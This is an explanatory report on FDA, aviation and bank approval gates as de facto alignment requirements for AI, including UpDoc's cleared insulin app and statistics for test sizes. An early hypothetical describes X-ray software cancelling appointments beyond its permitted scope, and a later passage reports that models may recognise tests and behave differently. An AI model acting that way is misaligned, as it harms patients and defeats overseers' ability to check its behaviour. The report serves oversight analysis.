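# Sector approval rules as alignment requirements for AI: medical devices, aviation and banking

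## What is a sector approval gate, and when does it work as an alignment requirement?

A sector approval gate is a check that a system must pass before anyone uses it for a regulated task, by satisfying either a regulator or a firm under that regulator's supervision. Regulators of medicine, aviation and banking use these gates to decide, or strongly influence, whether a firm may use software for a task that can injure people or lose them a great deal of money. The gates are older than today's AI, but AI systems now have to pass through them, so a developer who wants to sell to a hospital, an aircraft maker or a bank has to produce the evidence the gate requires. If enough developers organise their work around that evidence, the gate's requirements become a de facto standard, which developers follow in practice although no law names it as the general standard.

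Such a standard might concern the alignment of AI systems, or it might concern only how often their answers are right.

### Alignment and accuracy

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors whose lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. For a system already in use in a hospital or a bank, this means that it is aligned if it pursues the purpose people set for it, stays within the scope they permitted, and remains correctable by them. An alignment requirement demands evidence of those properties.

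An accurate system can still do things nobody permitted. Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads the urgent ones first, and it sorts correctly 99 times in 100. The software also has access to the booking system, and it begins to cancel follow-up appointments for patients whose images look normal. Nearly all of the cancellations are medically sound. The system would score very well on an accuracy test, but nobody permitted it to cancel appointments, and the staff may not find out that it does until a patient with a missed tumour fails to appear.

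In the hospital, the software departed from its intended purpose, but users can cause a similar gap by misapplying a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

Not everyone uses the word "alignment" in this way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three concepts that researchers regularly conflate. Under "task reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and any shortfall from the most competent possible output counts as misalignment. "Social judiciousness" concerns whether a system, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns powerful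 future systems that might optimise for outcomes nobody wanted and hide that they are doing so. If alignment means task reliability, an accuracy test is an alignment test, because even the one X-ray in a hundred that the software sorts wrongly counts as misalignment. Most sector gates would then easily qualify as alignment requirements. A definition based on purpose, scope and correction requires more, though it leaves out most of social judiciousness.

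Jha and colleagues also argue that progress on one concept can be a setback on another. Reducing a language model's fabrications makes it more reliable at its tasks, but researchers worried about takeover may object that this also makes a misaligned system more capable. A gate that pushes developers towards accuracy therefore does not necessarily push them towards alignment in the other senses.

One natural advantage of sector gates is that they usually judge a product in a particular use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that alignment in deployment depends on workflow, accountability and how the work of noticing and fixing mistakes is divided, none of which a tester can find in a model's weights or final answers. On this view, how aligned the X-ray software is depends partly on what the hospital connected it to.

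### Three kinds of gate

The gates differ most in their legal force. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices of moderate or high risk before a maker may market them. It often does so through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many of the FDA's documents about AI are only recommendations, so a maker may prove its case in a different way, but it must still prove it because statute and regulation require authorisation.

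In aviation, the gate is design certification, in which an authority examines an aircraft design and decides whether it meets the safety requirements. The authority usually approves software as part of the aircraft or its equipment, so the evidence has to show how the code's behaviour affects the safety of the whole aircraft.

Bank supervisors rely on guidance that a bank applies to itself and that examiners may then review. The bank's own staff validate a model, challenge it and decide on its use. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that their guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. Unlike a medical device maker that lacks authorisation, a bank with an urgent business need may start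 using a model before it has finished validating it, provided it takes more care over the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

### The terms of the evidence

At each of these gates, reviewers judge a system against its intended use, which covers the stated task, users and setting. In the hospital example, the intended use is sorting images for a radiologist. The cancelled appointments are a breach because they fall outside that use.

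Validation is evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. Systems engineers distinguish it from verification. In the glossary of the Singapore Consensus, validation concerns whether the engineers built the right system, and verification concerns whether they built it correctly. In machine learning, "validation data" often means the data that developers use to choose between candidate models during training. The FDA avoids this usage in its glossary of digital health and AI terms because "validation" already has a regulatory definition. It calls those data "tuning data" and reserves "test data" for cases kept out of training and used to estimate the algorithm's performance afterwards.

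Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour after it enters use. A hospital or manufacturer collects data on real cases and looks for falling performance, misuse and safety problems. It mainly looks for drift, a change in performance over time because the inputs, the users or the model have changed. According to the FDA's glossary, inputs in medicine can change because patients differ from those in the training data, diseases become more or less common, or clinics collect their data in new ways. In a bank, the causes are new products, new clients and changing markets.

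Change control is the set of rules that decide which modifications need new evidence or new permission. How hard this is depends on the type of model. A locked model keeps its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, fixed between approved releases. An adaptive model keeps learning during use, so the same input may produce different outputs in March and June. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically contained only locked algorithms. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) lets a maker obtain permission in advance for a described set of changes. It applies both to updates that software installs automatically and to updates that need a human decision.

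Locking a model prevents only the drift that comes from changes to the model itself. Its performance can still get steadily worse as the patient population changes. The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that always gives the same answer to the same input. This definition works well for an image classifier, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently even when its parameters are fixed.

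### Four tests

Four questions decide whether a gate works as an alignment requirement.

For the gate to have force, someone must be able to stop the sale or use of a system that lacks the required evidence, or at least impose a penalty the firm would rather avoid. Advice without consequences may still shape good practice, but a developer close to a deadline can ignore it.

A gate can work as an alignment requirement only for the AI its legal definition covers, which may not include all the AI in use. The US bank guidance, for instance, leaves out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks in several steps. A bank must work out its own controls for those. It may therefore validate its credit model thoroughly under the guidance, while the assistant that drafts letters to the same borrowers falls outside it.

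Whether a sector approval gate works as an alignment requirement depends partly on whether the evidence it requires covers the behaviour that alignment concerns. An error rate on test images shows how well the software does its task, but not whether it stays within scope or can be corrected. The Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing AI agents that evidence about scope and correctability could address, including interruptibility, human oversight and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A reviewer who applied least privilege to the X-ray software would have asked why it could write to the booking system, a question that no number of test images would have prompted.

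An approval gate should still apply after an update, because the evidence describes only the tested version. If the maker can replace the model the following week without new evidence, the approved product may no longer be the one in use. But requiring a full new application for every small correction will lead makers to put off corrections, including those that improve safety.

A gate has to do reasonably well on all four. A legally binding gate that covers every product in a sector does nothing to secure alignment if makers only have to report accuracy, and excellent questions about scope and oversight achieve little if firms can decline to answer them. But a gate cannot require certainty. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military AI, treats alignment as a gate before deployment and concedes that complete assurance of it is arguably impossible,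 especially in an open-ended environment. It proposes that commanders should be satisfied that the system will pursue the right objectives in the right way. How much evidence they should need is partly a statistical question.

### The rule of three

Developers often support a claim of safety with a count of test cases in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three shows how much such a count is worth. Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

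(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 such trials, and fewer than 1 in a million needs 3 million, which would take nearly six years of continuous testing at one case a minute.

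The rule comes to AI from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short series of operations without complications as proof that a technique was safe. The rule can also be used to work out how many subjects a trial needs to detect a rare harm. If a new drug causes a serious reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs 3,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, as BMJ's *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (2017) explains. Most trials are large enough to detect benefits but not rare harms, so regulators usually approve medicines before anyone fully knows how the benefits and harms compare. This is a large part of the case for monitoring medicines after approval, and the same reasoning applies to software.

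Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests, in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, finds that 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at the 95% level, so a well-known set of 520 prompts is easily large enough. The same set is nearly useless for rarer harms. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is 77% as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that, so the result should hardly change anyone's mind about which rate is correct.

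Three thousand trials is also a minimum, and requiring no failures in so few trials is harsh on the developer. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the claim allows, has only about a 22% chance of passing. A fairer test uses many more cases and allows some failures. Giving that system an 80% chance of passing, while giving a system that fails 1 in 1,000 times only a 5% chance, takes roughly 19,500 cases with up to twelve failures allowed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) frames the problem this way for safety-related AI, with limits on the chances of both rejecting a good system and passing a bad one.

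These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 3,000 slight variations on one prompt amounts to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, and 3,000 X-rays from one hospital with one make of scanner support a claim only about that hospital. To support a broader claim, a tester needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs in practice, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that modelling this seems impossible at first sight, at least in any manageable way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that puts an upper bound on the probability that the next session will produce a kind of failure testers have not yet seen, such as an agent deleting a database for the first time. The method can correct for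 test tasks that differ from real ones, provided the tester knows how they differ. A developer can also check the bound after every trial and stop when it is low enough. By contrast, the rule of three loses its 95% guarantee if a developer keeps testing until 3,000 trials in a row succeed and ignores the earlier failures.

Some AI models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, a problem that drug trials do not have. The Singapore Consensus warns that this erodes trust in the validity of some assessments. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the test cases no longer resemble real use, and neither careful sampling nor a larger sample fixes this.

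The count also applies to only one version of the system. When a maker retrains a model after 3,000 clean trials, the count strictly restarts at zero for the new version, and change control determines how much of the old evidence still applies.

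## What must an AI medical device show to be cleared in the United States?

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, and can often do so without a study on patients. How much evidence the maker needs depends on the route to market, which depends mainly on the device's risk class.

### Device classes and routes to market

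The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers in every class must meet general controls, such as registering the device, following good manufacturing practice and labelling it truthfully. Class I covers simple devices such as bandages, and most of them need no FDA review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including nearly all AI devices. A class II maker usually needs 510(k) clearance and may also have to meet special controls the FDA has written for that type of device. Class III covers devices that could seriously injure a patient if they failed, such as pacemakers. Their makers need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

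In a 510(k) submission, the maker compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. If a new device has no predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can take the De Novo route. The maker then shows that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison, and the FDA creates a classification for the new type. Later makers may use that device as their predicate.

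Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI devices between 1995 and 2025. Of these, 1,376 were 510(k) clearances, 37 were De Novo grants and 17 were premarket approvals. The FDA issued 331 of the 1,430 authorisations in 2025. Its radiology reviewers handled about three-quarters of the total.

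To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technological characteristics differ from the predicate's, the differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that a predicate may itself have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing, so small risks can build up over generations of devices. They add that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to devices with no AI in them. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled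 can serve as a predicate.

A hospital can also learn little from clearance about how two cleared products compare. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI that characterises plaque in the coronary arteries, concludes that clearance certifies neither clinical benefit nor comparability between current devices. Two cleared products may therefore measure the same patient's plaque differently. US regulation forbids makers to present clearance as official approval of a device.

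### Contents of a software submission

A 510(k) submission for software consists largely of documents about how the maker designed and tested the software. A hypothetical app that takes blood glucose readings by voice and adjusts a patient's insulin shows how these documents relate to one another.

The maker first states the intended use: the app is for adults with type 2 diabetes who follow their doctor's treatment plan. In a hazard analysis, the maker then lists the ways the software could hurt such a patient. For example, the patient may say "one-fifteen" and the app may record 150. If the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL, the true reading calls for no change, but the recorded one may call for more insulin, which could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. To reduce that risk, the maker writes a requirement that the app read every number back and wait for the patient to confirm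 it.

A traceability table links the hazard to the requirement, the requirement to the part of the design that implements it, and that part to a test, so a reviewer can find hazards that no requirement addresses and requirements that nobody tested. Verification shows that the app reads back every number, and validation shows that patients end up with the right dose. The maker also needs human factors studies, in which people like the intended users carry out the critical tasks, because a confirmation step does little good if tired patients say yes without listening. Cybersecurity documents cover threats from outsiders, such as an intruder who alters a reading on its way to the server.

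The FDA expects more documentation for software that could do more harm. Nothing in this list sets a minimum accuracy or requires a clinical study. However, the FDA can ask for clinical data, and the special controls for some device types require it.

### Duties after sale

Once a device is on the market, the maker's legal duties mostly concern things that go wrong. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a maker must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries to which its device may have contributed, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The maker normally has 30 days to report, but only five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report. The FDA collects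 the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

The maker must also run a quality system. In its December 2025 letter clearing UpDoc's insulin app, the FDA (2025) listed the parts of that system at the time, including design controls, procedures for products that fail to meet their specification, and corrective and preventive action. A maker has to review, approve and document every design change, even one that needs no new submission.

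Makers start most recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. Makers must notify the agency when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. A recall does not always take a product off the market, and for software it may mean only that users install a corrected version.

None of these duties requires every maker to keep measuring its model's accuracy, and drift may never cause an incident that anyone has to report.

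### UpDoc's clearance

UpDoc's app is a prescription product that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. It is a useful test of the clearance process because the company says it contains a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FDA received the submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later as K253281. The app's predicate was the d-Nav System, an older product that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose.

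The FDA classified UpDoc's app as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation whose title refers to predictive lung-function calculators. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, that regulation covers calculators that use empirical equations and has no detailed list of special controls. UpDoc therefore faced no requirements written for conversational AI.

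The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* and the company's summary describe how the app works. A clinician first enters a treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the glucose target and the response to worrying symptoms. The patient then reports glucose readings, doses taken, meals and symptoms by typing them in or by talking or chatting with a conversational component called the UpDoc Agent. The app can also take readings directly from a glucose meter. Cloud software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan, and the patient can receive the new instructions through the agent.

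The plan limits what the software can do. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, a dose can change by no more than 20% at a time, so a patient on 20 units could go up to 24 at most. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician. These features matter for alignment because they keep the software within the scope a clinician has permitted and involve a person when a case falls outside it. However, the FDA's documents present them as design features and give no figures for how well they work, such as how often the software would detect the symptom when a patient mentions a tight chest in passing while reporting a glucose reading.

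Lawyers at Steptoe, a US law firm, describe the dosing logic as a locked-down, deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same dose for the same inputs, and say that the language model handles only the conversation. In the FDA's decision summary, the word "deterministic" appears only in the part about the app's predetermined change control plan, which requires every change to maintain deterministic dosing logic. Because changes must maintain this logic, the cleared version presumably already has it.

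The FDA marked both clinical studies and non-clinical performance "Not applicable" in its decision summary, and UpDoc reported in its own summary that it did no clinical testing. The FDA based its decision on software documentation and human factors studies. UpDoc supplied requirements and specifications traceable to the intended use, verification and validation protocols with test evidence, a risk analysis and cybersecurity documents. The FDA treated the software as a "major" level of concern because the app recommends insulin doses. For the human factors studies, UpDoc recruited clinicians who manage diabetes care and adults with type 2 diabetes who had varying experience with technology. The FDA concluded that both groups could use the app without errors that would endanger patients.

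This evidence suits a dose calculator well, because engineers can test a fixed formula thoroughly and a clinical trial would add little to the proof that it calculates correctly. It is less informative about the conversation. Even a deterministic algorithm will compute the wrong dose if it receives the wrong glucose reading, and an agent could also misstate a correct dose to the patient. According to Innolitics, the main risk from the language model is that it will extract or pass on the wrong facts. The tests may well have covered this, but the FDA's summary does not give the number of participants or test conversations, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to work out what error rate the tests ruled out.

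### The missing language model

UpDoc (2026) announced the FDA clearance in a June 2026 press release, calling it the first for medical software that uses patient-facing large language models. The FDA's public documents do not confirm this. Neither the decision summary nor the clearance letter with the company's summary mentions a language model, or AI of any kind. The closest references are to the "UpDoc Agent", its "Conversation Service", and voice and chat interfaces. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a client alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, attributes the "first" claim to the company.

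The app probably contains a language model. Innolitics cites press reports from 2024 that UpDoc was using several, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The confidential submission may have described the current model in detail, but the public record does not identify the model, its version or its prompts. A hospital cannot find out from these documents whether the FDA examined the model or whether the supplier has since replaced it.

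The press release also describes more than the FDA cleared. In UpDoc's example, the platform detects drift in a patient's glucose, adjusts the insulin, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the health record. The cleared indications cover insulin instructions under a clinician's plan and do not mention ordering tests. Some of the other functions may not legally need clearance, but a reader could easily assume that the FDA had reviewed the whole platform.

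UpDoc's release also cites a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, this randomised trial tested a voice-based system for managing insulin prescriptions and ended in December 2022, about a year before the company first publicly reported using large language models. The FDA's documents do not mention the trial, and it could not show how the current conversational component behaves.

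The cleared device's design may matter more to developers than the evidence for it. Innolitics advises companies seeking a 510(k) clearance to turn free conversation into structured data, apply deterministic clinical logic to that data, and define when the software must stop or call for help. It also advises against letting the language model make final clinical decisions unless the company can validate it in that role. If developers follow such advice, a single clearance could set a de facto standard for medical agents, but Innolitics sells regulatory services and offers no evidence that developers are following it. Steptoe's lawyers instead expect later applicants to give the model a little more of the decision with each product.

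### How makers validated cleared devices

Like UpDoc, many AI devices have reached the market without a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues examined the public records of 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that they had done none for 218 (24%). For the remaining 180, it was unclear from the records whether a study had been done.

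Even a reported study may be weak evidence. Of the 505, the records listed 193 as retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the device on existing data. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The records gave no design for the other 259. Fewer than a third of the 505 provided results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients often could not tell whether a device works as well for them.

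Most of the studies were also small. Lin and colleagues reviewed 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found a median of 300 participants among those with a reported sample size. A study of that size can estimate overall accuracy reasonably well, but about three-quarters of such studies would include no case of an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract information from the FDA's summaries of more than 1,200 devices. The share of summaries that described testing at more than one site rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Testing at several sites makes it less likely that a device works only with one hospital's scanners and patients. The share that described a prospective study stayed at around 10%. The model matched human readers about 82% of the time on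 the number of sites, so these trends are more reliable than any single entry.

Very few makers have shown that their device improves patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to registered clinical trials. Three of those trials had a primary endpoint that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for these outcomes.

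The title overstates the finding somewhat. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and did not systematically search for unregistered studies, so they may have missed some evidence. They probably would not have counted UpDoc's Stanford trial, for instance, because the FDA's documents do not refer to it. An outcome trial is also a demanding test for software that only measures the volume of an organ on a scan. Still, even ten times the reported number would cover only about 2% of the devices.

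### Recalls

Recalls are a rough check on whether the clearance process lets faulty devices through. Around one in twenty AI devices has been recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), with a median time from authorisation to recall of 458 days.

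These early recalls suggest that ordinary use quickly exposes faults the premarket tests missed. Both studies examined whether clinical evidence would have helped. In the data that Ren and colleagues used, makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose records lacked this information. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

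They did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which matters because Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of standalone software. Once their statistical model accounted for this and other characteristics, the link between clinical evidence and recalls became much weaker. Devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. These studies therefore do not prove that better validation prevents recalls, though it may well do so.

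Many of the recalls were unrelated to AI. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed three-quarters of them to software problems, including wrong doses and flipped images. The others include a short-lived battery, a probe handle that might crack, and grease that left marks on head scans.

Recall counts also depend on how carefully makers look for faults and how readily they recall products, so a careless company with serious faults may have fewer recalls than a careful one with minor faults. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so their figures would not include a dangerous error that a company fixed quietly. A large share of AI devices were also cleared recently and have had less time to accumulate recalls.

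In 12 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found that people had not used the device as its maker expected, which was the most common problem. A review that judges a device against its intended use can miss this kind of failure, because the device may work as described for users who follow the instructions.

### Adverse event reports

Adverse event reports should reveal harm sooner than recalls do, but they cover devices unevenly. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 cleared AI devices, most of which had few reports or none. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers say fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but in their own breakdown the four largest product types account for only 82%.

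A device with few reports is not necessarily safe. Nobody knows how often clinicians use each product, so the reports cannot give a rate of harm, and a company with many reports may be more diligent about filing them. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date.

Even the basic categories of death, injury and malfunction are unreliable. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed under "death", and both stated that the device had not caused it. When Li, He and colleagues had a language model reclassify 1,841 reports, its category differed from the maker's in 119 cases. Human reviewers examined the six of these that involved a death. All agreed that three reports filed as deaths described malfunctions, and that one filed as an injury described the death of a patient who had stopped breathing during an MRI scan.

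Some AI failures are invisible in any single case, so better paperwork would not reveal them. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 would be ill if its predictions were accurate. But a healthy patient has no reason to complain, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being well. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, which the reporting system does not require anyone to do.

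The same system would also be poor at detecting software that exceeds its permitted scope. If the X-ray software from the earlier example cancelled follow-up appointments, a report would reach the FDA only if someone traced a patient's missed tumour to the cancellation and the cancellation to the software.

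## How might the FDA judge devices built on generative AI?

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, describes how the agency might rate the risk of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA left open whether it could act on these ideas under existing law or would need new powers. For now, makers have to meet the same requirements as before.

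The paper contains 26 questions, which anyone could answer until 19 October. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all took part.

Formal policy may still be years away. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but that the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, such as authorising the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had given it express authority. If the same happens with generative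 AI, developers will have to infer the standard from the FDA's new discussion paper and the products it clears.

### Why the FDA doubts that sampling is enough

MedTech Dive notes that most AI devices the FDA has authorised contain no generative AI. A later MedTech Dive article reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, although UpDoc says its cleared insulin app contains a language model.

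A typical older device takes one kind of input, such as a chest X-ray, and gives one of a few possible answers, so its maker can test it on a sample of images and compare each answer with the correct one. The FDA, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, writes that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. Users can type anything into a generative device, and it may answer the same question differently on different days or fabricate some answers. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the agency's view that testing a sample of inputs and outputs may therefore be impractical.

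If a patient could reply in just ten meaningfully different ways at each turn, a conversation with six replies could take a million different courses. Testers can still rely on sampling, because the rule of three holds however many conversations are possible, provided that they pick real ones at random. But before a device goes on sale, its maker has no real conversations to pick from, and invented ones may leave out what worried patients say. Most medical questions also have many acceptable answers, so someone with clinical training has to judge each response.

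### The two risk axes

The FDA would set its expectations for each function of a device by rating that function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes four levels. At the lowest, the software gives information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the second, it gives information that directs an action. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest, it acts fully autonomously. The second scale measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

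Several of the FDA's examples show how the axes combine. Software that suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, since a wrong answer usually means a few more days of itching. Software that tells people whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain ranks high. It only provides information, but it directs the patient to act, and a patient who wrongly stays at home may die. A system that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without waiting for a doctor ranks higher still, because it acts alone and the drugs can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient. The FDA places autonomous prescribing of antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection lower than the stroke system, so autonomy alone does not rank a function that high.

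*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz explains that less human oversight raises the probability that a wrong output will hurt someone.

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a maker could not lower a device's rating by changing the label or adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information about insulin may end with advice to take four more units. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to check for directive outputs even if they market a product as purely informational.

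The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Covington points out that the agency also has not said which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, it argues, two makers might classify similar devices differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It also opposes letting the axes become a new classification system in practice, since statute already determines a device's class and route to market.

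The Chamber's most persuasive point is its concern about sharp boundaries. Suppose a chatbot could say either "chest pain like this can be a sign of a heart attack" or "call an ambulance now". If the second wording required far more testing, a maker would have a reason to choose the first, even though the second is safer for someone having a heart attack. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually with risk so that companies design their products to reduce danger rather than to avoid a stricter category.

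Business and patients have different interests in how the FDA treats software that patients use directly. The FDA suggests that this software may belong higher on the consequences axis because patients cannot check the output. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume this, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but it depends on patients waiting for the appointment, which a maker would need to show.

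Physicians are likely to disagree most about the autonomous end of the first axis. In June 2026, before the paper appeared, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously, but the FDA's grid includes fully autonomous functions, which would need more evidence. The AMA still supports grading devices by risk. In a press release on the FDA's oversight of generative AI, it called for risk-based rules that protect patients and support responsible innovation.

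### The competency approach

Nobody can list in advance every input a generative AI device might receive, so the FDA looked to how medicine tests doctors. Licensing boards test a range of skills rather than every possible case, and the doctor then practises under supervision and is assessed again later. The FDA would similarly begin with benchmarking, which means running large numbers of standard tests outside the clinic. It would then seek confirmation under more realistic conditions and keep assessing the device in use.

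Makers would have to test the finished product as they intend to deploy it. A good score for the foundation model would not be enough, because a product's instructions, data sources and safeguards can change its answers.

The FDA proposes ten benchmark elements, and the choice for any one device would depend on its intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
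| Safety | Recognition and escalation | Whether the device spots an emergency in time, without alarming everyone |
| Safety | Scope and boundaries | Whether it keeps to its task when users push it elsewhere |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Whether its confidence fits the evidence and it hands over when it should |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
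| Clinical proficiency | Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible readings |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement of blind trust |
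| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Similar answers after rewording, reordering or repetition |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Safe planning, detection of tool errors, human checkpoints |

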